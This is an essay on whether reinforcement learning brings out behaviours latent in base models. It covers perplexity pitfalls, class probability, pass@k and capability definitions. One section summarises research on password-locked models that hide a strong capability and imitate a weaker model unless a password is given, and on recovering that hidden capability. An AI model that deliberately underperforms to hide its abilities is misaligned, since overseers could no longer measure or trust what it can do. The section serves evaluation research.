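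Perplexity is a poor test of latency, partly because it can fall when an answer repeats the question word for word. The model gives the repeated tokens probabilities close to 1, which lowers the average surprisal (negative log-probability) per token. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens with a surprisal of 1 nat each, for a perplexity of 2.72. Adding a 200-token restatement of the problem at the start, at 0.01 nats per token, raises the total surprisal from 300 nats to 302. The text is now less probable, but its perplexity falls to 1.83. Reasoning models often restate the problem, check their work and repeat earlier results, and RL can make responses much longer. DAPO-32B, an RL-trained model in Wu and colleagues' study, writes 4,989 tokens on average, against 1,426 for its base model.

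A low average can also hide the one step that matters. Take the 500-token solution at 0.5 nats per token and suppose that a single token in it, the one that introduces the crucial trick, had a probability of one in a billion under the base model. That token costs 20.7 nats. The perplexity of the whole solution goes from 1.65 to 1.72, a difference nobody would notice in a plot, although the base model would take that step only once in a billion visits to that point. The tokens after the trick may all be easy, because the base model scores each token with the text before it in view. It gets to see the trick before it scores what follows from it. (The base model might also have introduced the trick in other words, in which case the token's low probability means little. The average can't distinguish the two situations.)

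Then there is the effect of reduced variety. The average surprisal, under the base model p, of texts from a trained model q has two parts:

average surprisal = H(q) + KL(q‖p),

where H(q) is the entropy of the trained model's texts and the second term is, as before, the KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model's own solutions cost 250 nats on average. A trained model with an entropy of 100 nats and a divergence of 100 nats writes solutions that cost the base model only 200 nats, which at equal length is a lower perplexity than that of the base model's own solutions. Yet a divergence of 100 nats means that a typical solution from the trained model is e^100, or about 10^43, times more probable under that model than under the base model. The low perplexity came from the trained model having become more predictable. Since RL often makes a model's answers less varied, a finding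 that they look unsurprising to the base model is roughly what one would expect whether or not the training added anything.

The February version of *The Invisible Leash?* treats low perplexity as a sign that a behavior was already present. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by two outside models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and scored them with their 1.5-billion-parameter base model and with ProRL, its RL-trained descendant. On olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions was 1.41 under the base model and 1.28 under ProRL. Wu and colleagues called the difference modest and took it as a sign that ProRL's new successes were variants of reasoning the base model could already reach. But the gap is about 0.097 nats per token, which over a solution of 1,000 tokens makes ProRL about 10^42 times more likely to write the text. Neither the per-token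 gap nor the per-text ratio shows whether the base model could solve the problems.

The same table suggests that perplexity depends heavily on style. The base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on DeepSeek-R1's writing. On AIME 2024 problems that neither the base model nor ProRL had solved, DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a perplexity of 1.82 under the base model and Claude Sonnet 4's had 8.76. Under ProRL, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose to 14.91. Wu and colleagues concede that differences in format contribute, but they attribute most of the rise to RLVR narrowing the range of solutions the model favors. That is possible, but the much larger proportional gap between DeepSeek-R1's and Claude's solutions, on the same problems and under the same base model, is easier to explain by the base model's familiarity with DeepSeek-R1's writing than by any difference in the mathematics.

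So a solution can have low perplexity even if it includes a step the base model could not reach, and a familiar solution can have high perplexity just because its style is unfamiliar. Yue and colleagues' samples from the base model are much better evidence, because the model has to find the answer itself.

### Where one exact text is the right thing to measure

Some behaviors consist of a single text. If the question is whether a model can recite a passage from a book, a paraphrase doesn't count, so the relevant probability is that of the exact passage. The same goes for a password or a credit-card number that got into the training data.

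Researchers used to test for memorization by splitting a training text into a beginning and a continuation, giving the model the beginning, and checking whether greedy decoding reproduced the continuation. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction*, object that this yields a single yes or no, while real systems sample and users can ask repeatedly. They compute the probability of the exact continuation, which takes one pass through the network and no sampling at all. If that probability is p, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of extracting the passage is

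n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, this gives 693 attempts. Greedy decoding might well fail to produce such a passage, but a determined user would still get it within an afternoon. The cutoff of 1/n from the start of this section works as intended here.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to whole books in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, they found that about 42% of the first Harry Potter book consisted of passages whose 50-token continuations the model would reproduce with a probability above one half. A probability that high requires an average of at least 0.986 per token. In new prose at 1 nat per token, a specific 50-token continuation would have a probability of about 2 × 10^-22, so skill at predicting ordinary English cannot explain these figures.

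LeBrun and colleagues saw the effect of exposure in a controlled setting. They trained new models on sentences drawn from their first GPT-2 model, whose probabilities they could compute exactly. After about five passes through the data, one of the new models gave the training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities. It still gave new sentences from the same source too little probability, and the shortfall was worst for the rarest ones. Having seen an exact text leaves a mark on that text's probability, and this is what a memorization test looks for. (Even here, one changed comma makes a different text, so the exact probability understates how much a model can copy nearly word for word.)

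Linguists have long argued about what the probability of a single sentence can reveal. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would treat both as equally remote. He concluded that grammar can't be a matter of probability. He was wrong about statistical models. Pereira (2000), in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory*, used newspaper text to train a simple model that grouped words into classes, and it made the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. LeBrun and colleagues make a similar point with a sentence about somebody filling a Montreal pond with Diet Coke. It has probably never appeared in any sample of English, but most people would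 still consider it far more probable than a string of malformed words.

Chomsky was right that probability and grammaticality are different things. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) models a writer who first has something to say and then puts it into words, usually grammatically but sometimes with a mistake. The probability of a sentence then depends on how common its message is as well as on its grammar. "He don't know" is ungrammatical in standard English but much more probable than most grammatical sentences about fisheries. Comparing sentences that express the same message removes most of the message's effect. "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here" mean the same thing and differ by one word, so a large difference in their probabilities probably reflects what the language model has learned about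 agreement.

Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as expected if both depend on the same message. The differences in probability within pairs also correlated with differences in human judgments. Without the pairing, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped so much that no single cutoff separated them well.

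## Latency as the total probability of a class of outputs

A person who wants a problem solved doesn't care which correct solution the model writes, so it makes sense to add up the probabilities of all of them, as Wu and colleagues do in the later version of their paper. The same sum works for any behavior class, meaning a set of outputs that count as the same behavior. The result is the class probability s, the chance that one sampled output falls in the class. As with a single text, the chance of at least one success in n independent samples is

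1 − (1 − s)^n.

The 500-token solution discussed earlier has a probability of 2.7 × 10^-109. Suppose that the base model solves the same problem in 2% of its attempts, so that s = 0.02. If no correct solution is more probable than this one, the class of correct solutions must have at least 7 × 10^106 members. A run of 256 samples then has a chance of at most 7 × 10^-107 of containing any particular correct solution, but a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98^256) of containing at least one.

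The probability of one solution is s times its probability among the correct solutions. The 250 nats in the earlier example are therefore the sum of 3.9 nats (−ln 0.02) for producing any correct solution and 246.1 nats for producing this one rather than another correct one. Only the 3.9 nats are relevant to whether the model can solve the problem.

The drift that training requires also depends on whether the target is this exact solution or any correct answer. Writing only this exact solution takes 250 nats of KL divergence, as before. Wu and colleagues prove that the smallest drift that makes a model always correct comes from keeping the base model's distribution and removing the wrong answers. The KL divergence of that change is −ln s, which is 3.9 nats here.

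Adding up 10^107 probabilities one by one is impossible, so a researcher estimates their sum, s, by drawing samples and taking the share that pass the verifier. If 5 of 256 samples pass, the estimate is 0.0195, with a standard error of about 0.009. Wu and colleagues define s under the decoding settings in use, so s depends on temperature and top-p. When top-p excludes a token, some solutions become impossible, but the class usually contains many others that avoid it.

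Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, arrive at the same sum by asking how much work it takes to find an answer. They treat a reasoning model as a random process and measure the work of finding one particular path as its length divided by its probability. For the 500-token solution this comes to about 2 × 10^111 tokens. But in many tasks any path that ends in a correct answer will do, and for these the right notion "aggregates their probabilities". Let F(t) be the chance of reaching a correct answer within t tokens. A program that abandons each failed attempt after t tokens and starts again will use at most t / F(t) tokens on average before it succeeds. With F(500) = 0.02, this bound is 25,000 tokens.

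Achille and Soatto measure a task's difficulty at the cutoff t that minimizes this quantity. A program can come within a logarithmic factor of the optimum without being given the best cutoff, by following a standard schedule of restarts. Counting tokens also accounts for differences in response length. In Wu and colleagues' data, the RL-trained model ProRL writes 6,479 tokens per response on average and its base model writes 10,422, so a thousand attempts by the base model produce about 60% more text than a thousand by ProRL.

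### Accessible support

Class probability is a number, while the question of whether a behavior is latent seems to call for a yes or no. Li and Liu offer a way to answer it with accessible support, the practical alternative to nominal support mentioned earlier. They describe it as a landscape over behavior classes. What belongs to it depends on the base model, the decoding method, the signal that evaluates outputs and the compute budget. They present it as a diagnostic concept without a single correct estimator, and they sort the effects of training into four regimes:

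| Regime | The behavior in the base model | What improvement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common under ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that stabilize it, as with following a format |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but it appears in repeated sampling | A reward or verifier that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a series of improbable intermediate steps | Search, rewards for partial progress, tools or interaction |
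| Unsupported | Has no probability at all | New data, a different architecture or another source of information |

Li and Liu count demonstration-covered elicitation and tail reweighting as elicitation because both stay within the accessible support, even though tail reweighting can produce a large jump on a benchmark. They suggest testing whether the base model already succeeds with more samples.

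A tail and a barrier differ only in degree when measured by s. A behavior that requires many improbable steps still has some class probability, so enough samples would eventually produce it. The distinction is useful mainly because different remedies, such as checking each step, work on a long chain of steps.

One can object that the sampling budget is arbitrary. At s = 0.02, a researcher who draws 10 samples has only an 18% chance of seeing a success and will probably call the behavior absent. Another who draws 256 will almost certainly call it latent. This happens in practice. AceReason-Nemotron reported that an RL-trained model solved four AIME 2024 problems that its 7-billion-parameter base model had failed to solve in 64 samples. When Yue and colleagues drew more samples from the base model, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120.

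The objection applies to a yes-or-no verdict but not to s, which doesn't depend on how many samples anyone draws. A researcher can report s, or the success rate at every budget from one attempt to several thousand, and readers can apply whatever cutoff suits their purpose. The size of s is also more useful than a verdict for predicting what RL will do. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might find a correct answer whose probability is 1 in 10^4 or 10^5 with millions of samples, but is extremely unlikely to find one whose probability is 1 in 10^10.

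A training run also draws a limited number of samples for each problem. One of Yue and colleagues' runs had 450 steps, each with 8 samples for each of 128 problems from a set of 2,000. This is about 230 samples per problem over the whole run. Even without any improvement during training, those samples would contain four or five successes on average if s starts at 0.02. If s starts at 10^-5, the chance of even one success is about 0.2%.

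### Pass@k and the crossing curves

The usual way to report success at every budget is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An estimate from just k samples per problem would be noisy, so Yue and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. If 5 of 256 samples are correct, for example, the estimated pass@64 is 77%. The pass@k of a benchmark is the average over its problems.

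Pass@k is an average over problems, so one model can lead at small k and another at large k. For example, suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. After RL, the model solves 60 of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 54% to 2%. The base model leads from 46 attempts on, and at 256 it leads by 99.4% to 60%. Curves can cross like this only if training lowered s on some problems, since a model with a higher s on every problem would lead at every k.

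Yue and colleagues found such crossings at tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with versions that another group had trained by RLVR on school and competition problems. They gave every model the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

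They also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a range of problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. The success rates on Minerva fit these results. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero.

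Yue and colleagues' own training runs give a more qualified picture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
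| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 even at 256 attempts. So were models trained with five other algorithms, whose pass@256 ranged from 96.4% to 97.4%. On Omni-MATH, three of the six algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues' statement that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong for these runs, at least within 256 attempts. The loss of coverage became clear only with longer training, while single-attempt accuracy was still rising.

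Variety among the correct solutions to a single problem doesn't affect pass@k, because only s enters the formula. But pass@k does depend on how a model spreads its successes across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem in half of its attempts, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at ten attempts the inconsistent model reaches 99.9% and the consistent one stays at 50%. A user who takes a single answer and can't check it has no reason to prefer either model. The difference matters for latency, though, because the inconsistent model has a substantial s on every problem.

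Yue and colleagues tested whether lost variety explains the crossing. They raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy seems to account for only part of the gap. The test is somewhat crude, because a higher temperature makes the choice of every token more random and may not restore the particular approaches that training suppressed.

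Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate long solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and another trained by RLVR. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns, whereas RL stays within what the base model can reach. This is plausible, since the teacher's texts can contain steps that the student would almost never sample, but a higher curve doesn't show which steps were new.

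The base models in the published experiments have at most 32 billion parameters. In a 2025 conference talk, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary experiment that extended the finding to Magistral Medium, a larger model trained purely by RLVR. They limited the talk's conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community, and they say elsewhere that more scale could change the outcome.

### Questions gained and lost

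Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems, so Wu and colleagues compare which questions each model solves. The budget was 4,096 or 8,192 responses per question for most of the mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects. They compared ProRL-1.5B-v2 with its base model on 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 that the base model missed, 39 of them outside mathematics, and missed 175 that the base model solved.

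Losses outnumbered gains for every model in the study, though often by a smaller margin. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, gained 16 questions and lost 23. Some of these changes are noise. A question with s = 1/8,192 gets a correct response in 63% of runs of 8,192 samples, so even sampling the same model twice would produce apparent gains and losses. But noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and a split of 48 to 175 is far from even. Some of the losses may be lucky guesses that the model no longer makes after training.

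ProRL trained its model for an unusually long time and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty, which let the trained model move further from the original base model than a fixed reference would. It reports tasks that the base model never solved, however many samples were drawn, but the trained model always solved. It argues that the crossing curves are specific to subjects like mathematics, where the base model already had a lot of training, and that RLVR can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere.

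Wu and colleagues retested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, and concentrated on tasks that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the base model. They found that the base model often gave answers in a format that the verifier rejected, whereas ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and mostly used the expected format. So they clarified the prompts and accepted equivalent formats. The table shows the share of questions solved with one attempt and with the largest number of attempts they report:

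| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
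| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On hard graph coloring, where the model must color a network so that no two connected points match, the large gain came entirely on questions that the base model could also solve given enough attempts. Testing with only a few attempts can be misleading. On the dice task, the base model solved none of the questions in 4 attempts, about half in 1,024 and all in 8,192.

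Wu and colleagues count graph coloring with 20 vertices, arc_1d and boxnet as cases of real expansion. The evidence for graph coloring is the weakest. The base model solved 41% of the questions at 1,024 attempts, 76% at 2,048 and 90% at 4,096, so it would probably have caught up with ProRL given a few thousand more attempts. The jump to 76% is partly noise, because doubling the attempts can't raise an expected success rate of 41% above 65%. Boxnet is the most convincing case, because ProRL's lead stayed at about 14 percentage points from 2,048 attempts to 16,384. But the base model was still slowly solving more boxnet questions, so the result shows a large gap in s, not that the base model's s was zero.

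On family relationships, the base model solved every question given enough attempts, while ProRL solved 86% with two attempts and still only 86% with 512. Training had apparently lowered the success rate on about one question in seven from modest but usable to almost zero.

Longer training may make such losses worse. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training with DAPO, an RL method. On OlympiadBench, the number of questions lost relative to the starting model rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model had more gains than losses at some intermediate checkpoints but finished with more losses.

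They also compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example solutions. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same dataset. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of questions in one attempt, and the SFT model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67%, the starting model 63%, and the DAPO model 55%. SFT gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six benchmarks, so further training does not always reduce coverage. Li and Liu caution that such comparisons mean little unless we know where the example solutions came from, since the examples can carry information that the RL model never receives.

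### More varied tokens, fewer different answers

Wu and colleagues also measured variety at two levels, using 32 responses to each question on five mathematics benchmarks. Token-level entropy is the entropy per token from the earlier calculations. Answer-level entropy is the entropy of the final answers, including wrong ones. It is zero if all 32 responses give the same answer and about 3.5 nats if all 32 differ.

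| Model | Correct responses | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B (base) | 54.5% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 65.4% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 43.0% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| DAPO-32B | 61.3% | 0.29 | 0.61 |

In both pairs, RL made the model's token choices less certain but its final answers more consistent. In three other models, RL made both token choices and final answers more certain. Answer-level entropy fell and accuracy rose in every comparison.

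During DAPO-32B's training, the probability of a typical response fell while the total probability of correct responses rose. DAPO-32B's responses are also 3.5 times as long as the base model's. Multiplying average length by average entropy, as before, gives about 257 nats for a typical response from the base model and about 1,447 for one from DAPO-32B. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 10^-112 and 10^-628, each under the model that generated the response. The total probability of correct responses rose from 43% to 61%.

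### Long chains of steps

A class can contain an enormous number of texts and still have almost no probability. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right if the earlier ones are right, counting every acceptable way of writing the step. The class probability of a full solution is then 0.5^20, or about one in a million. With 100 steps at 90% each, it is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. The chance of at least one success in 8,192 samples is 0.8% in the 20-step case and 20% in the 100-step case. In a training run with 230 samples per problem, both behaviors are effectively absent, although the model is quite good at each step.

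Small improvements in each step greatly raise the overall success rate. If the reliability of each of the 100 steps rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate rises from 0.003% to 37%, about 14,000 times as high. A model that catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes gets the same improvement. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all steps are equally hard. If the model nearly always failed one step, the success rate would stay low however much the others improved.

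Wu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the expansion on tasks like graph coloring, which require many small operations to all be right. They hypothesize that the base model could already do each operation some of the time, and that RL made the operations reliable enough to combine. RL could also do this without rewarding a long solution, if training on short problems makes a step that long problems also use more reliable.

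Checking each step can have an even larger effect without any training. Suppose a verifier can test the steps of the 20-step solution one at a time, so that a program keeps each correct step and retries only the failures. Each step then takes two tries on average, and the whole solution takes about 40 single-step tries instead of about a million complete attempts. Achille and Soatto recommend keeping several partial attempts open and dividing the budget among them, instead of sampling whole solutions until one succeeds. Li and Liu would call the 20-step solution a case of barrier-crossing discovery, because the search changes how the model reaches the answer. The network's parameters are the same in both procedures, but the chance that one run ends in a correct solution is about one in a million with plain sampling and nearly 100% with step-by-step checking.

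## Latency as a property of the learned computation

Class probability s counts every correct output, whether the model worked out the answer or reached it by chance. Some people therefore think output probabilities are the wrong measure of latency, even when summed over a class. On their view, a behavior is latent only if the computation the network learned in pretraining can produce it.

### The calculator and the duck

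A commenter in the online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper distinguishes a neural network from the algorithm it has learned. For example, a network trained to work as a calculator gives "duck" some probability after "2 + 2 =" because it ends in a softmax. But the algorithm it learned is arithmetic, which never outputs "duck". The commenter argues that if something forces the network to produce that word, the network is no longer running the calculator algorithm and is just behaving randomly.

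The commenter extends this to large models with a thought experiment. Suppose we received a resolution of P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, from the year 3000 and forced Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to write it out token by token. The network gives this text a probability above zero, but the commenter expects the network's internal activity to be more or less random, unlike any line of thought the learned algorithm could follow. On this view, the successes found up to some number of samples are unlikely products of the algorithm, but those found in a googol (10^100) samples include texts that a randomly initialized network could have written just as well.

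This would explain why RL works on pretrained networks and fails on random ones, since only the pretrained algorithm makes sensible attempts. It would also mean that if a solution requires a computation the learned algorithm can't express, RL has as little to reinforce as it does in a random network.

Another participant replied that Yue and colleagues' results don't test this claim. Base models overtake RL-trained ones when both get many attempts, but that could happen just because the base model's outputs are more varied. The participant also described how RL could move a model away from its original algorithm. Training raises the probability of whatever computation led to a reward, the changed model then samples from a new distribution, and the next round reinforces what is rewarded in those samples. Suppose training can only reinforce a behavior that the current model shows at least once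 in a thousand samples, and that each such behavior, once common, raises the next one to that frequency. After four rounds, the model routinely does something that the base model would have done once in 10^12 samples. This works only if every intermediate behavior earns its own reward, which often doesn't happen when the verifier checks only the final answer.

The reply seems right that nothing in principle keeps RL within the original algorithm. The calculator argument also has a problem that the reply doesn't mention. A network computes its list of probabilities before the program draws a token, so the computation after "2 + 2 =" is the same whether the draw is "4" or "duck". If the network runs the calculator algorithm in one case, it also runs it in the other. Later steps can differ, because the network then processes a text with "duck" in it. But even a very improbable text doesn't have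 to produce random activity. People can follow proofs they could never have found, and a model may be able to do the same.

The change in kind would also come too late to affect any experiment. Even if a problem had 10^107 correct solutions of 500 tokens each, choosing tokens at random would produce one with probability 10^-2393. So the successes that researchers see in a few thousand samples don't come from a network that behaves like a random one.

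Lucky guesses do matter with this many attempts. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Such a guess is consistent with the learned algorithm, since a model can easily learn from text to end a failed calculation with a plausible number. To exclude lucky guesses, we need a separate account of when a success shows an ability.

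### When a success shows an ability

Philosophers disagree about what it means to say that a person can do something, and in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt one of the answers for language models. They think a model like the random typist discussed earlier, which they call UNIFORM, has almost no abilities, even though it could output any text.

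The running example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one vase right by luck, or get some wrong because the light is bad. Even a perfect score might not show the ability, because he could have memorized these particular vases, or he could be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

To handle all of these cases, Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional definition. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions and across many queries, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, and don't claim that models have intentions. They treat the model as the function that computes the scores, so the prompt and the sampling procedure count as background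 conditions.

They also give a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" The output is directed at addition if it changes when someone changes 23 to 24 and stays the same when someone only rewords the question. If the prompt also includes an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it won't change with the numbers. If the prompt is instead a request for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may produce 57 by chance, but the answer will probably change if someone rewords the prompt. In both cases, producing 57 isn't evidence that the model can add.

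To evaluate a model, a researcher discards the outputs that fail this test and asks whether the rest succeed reliably. This treats chance successes more strictly than class probability does. If the base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and the other 98% are genuine attempts that go wrong, it isn't able to solve the problem under those conditions, although Li and Liu would put the solution in its accessible support. The model has the ability only if some other prompt or sampling procedure would make success reliable. Harding and Sharadin don't fix a number for "reliably". They say the threshold depends on the capability, and that for something like hate speech a single instance may be enough to worry about.

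The account still needs behavior classes. Its test is whether the output stays the same, which is easy to check for a two-digit sum. But a sampled 500-token solution practically never comes out the same way twice, so "the same output" has to mean something like "the same final answer". Behavior classes also come up in the response to a standard objection. Suppose safety training worked so well that a model never tried to write hate speech. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although most people would say the model had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible amendment requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. In a footnote, they measure availability by the total probability of the strings that count as performing the action, which is a class probability.

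Harding and Sharadin's account clearly departs from output probabilities by allowing a model to have an ability that it rarely or never shows. They think most safety training leaves the model's ability in place and makes it much less likely to try to use it. A researcher who can't find the right prompt could look for such an ability by fine-tuning the model briefly. The fine-tuned network is strictly a new model, but if a tiny amount of training makes it succeed, this is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of training needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

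### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested brief fine-tuning on models in which they had hidden abilities themselves. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability, brings it out. For example, a prompt that asks for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not.

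To hide a capability, they trained a strong model on two kinds of examples. When the prompt contained a password, the example showed a strong answer. When it didn't, the example showed an answer written by a much weaker model. The resulting model performed well with the password and imitated the weak model without it. They then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning, without using the password, and tested the result on separate problems with greedy decoding. The table shows the main results of fine-tuning on good example answers:

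| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | Close to the level with the password |
| Competition math | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | Close to the level with the password |
| Explaining bugs in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | Large improvement, but well below the level with the password |
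| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | Close to the level with the password, after a few hundred examples |

On tasks that require long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a network to program, so the skill must have been in the network already, even though the model's ordinary outputs looked like those of a model with a seventh as many parameters. Examples from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and examples for one task could unlock a different task, in some cases even when each task had its own password.

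The password makes correct answers common, so their class probability was low only because it was measured under a prompt without the password. Knowing this doesn't help anyone who lacks the password. If it were ten random letters, there would be about 10^14 candidates to try, and s under each wrong one would look like the weak model's.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL with pass-or-fail rewards. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and was trained to imitate the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining bugs. It did worse on math because Pythia-1B is so bad at math that the locked model rarely wrote a correct solution to reward. When they locked a model to output tokens from a fixed random distribution, RL recovered nothing.

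This last result complicates the calculator argument. RL failed on that model just as it would on a random network, even though the model had a strong capability that the password would have brought out. So when RL fails to produce a behavior, the learned algorithm may lack that behavior, or the model may never have produced a success for RL to reward. The failure alone doesn't show which is the case.

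The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, and artificial locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained the strong behavior directly, which may make it unusually easy to bring back. The weak models had also learned to imitate the strong one, which gave RL some behavior to reinforce. To test whether locks added by fine-tuning are easier to open, they trained tiny networks to apply sequences of simple functions to four-digit inputs. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked by later fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

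The more basic limit is that the experimenters had hidden the capability themselves, so they could call its return elicitation. When a few examples improve an ordinary base model, nobody knows whether the model already had the skill or learned it from the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about earlier fine-tuning studies.

### How little RL changes inside the network

If RL only brings out computations that the network already has, the change it makes to the parameters might be small and simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked at this change directly. A network's parameters are mostly arranged in large matrices. For each matrix, they subtracted the base model's version from the RL-trained version to get the update ΔW, and split it into a sum of simple pieces:

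ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Here u_i and v_i are vectors of length 1, and σ_i is the size of the i-th piece, ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece is called rank-1 because it is one column vector times one row vector. The researchers kept only the largest piece, scaled it up to match the size of the full update, and added it to the base model.

Cai and colleagues report that the largest piece of the RL update recovers an average of 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance, across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and several RL algorithms. Updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation were 10 to 100 times larger, and one piece was not enough to reproduce their effects.

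The 99% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it is a ratio of accuracies, and the base model's accuracy isn't zero. One of the models, trained with GRPO, averaged 39.4% on six benchmarks after a tenth of its training and 51.5% at the end, so by the same ratio it had already "recovered" 76% at the earlier point. But the top piece still seems to account for nearly all of what RL added.

It is easy to see why such an update might count as elicitation. For an input vector x, the changed matrix computes

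(W + σuvᵀ)x = Wx + σ(v·x)u.

The first term is what the base model would have computed. The second adds a fixed direction, u, in proportion to how well the input matches v. This closely resembles steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to a network's internal activity while it runs, without changing any parameters. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A rank-1 update comes from training but works much like steering, so it doesn't fit clearly into either category.

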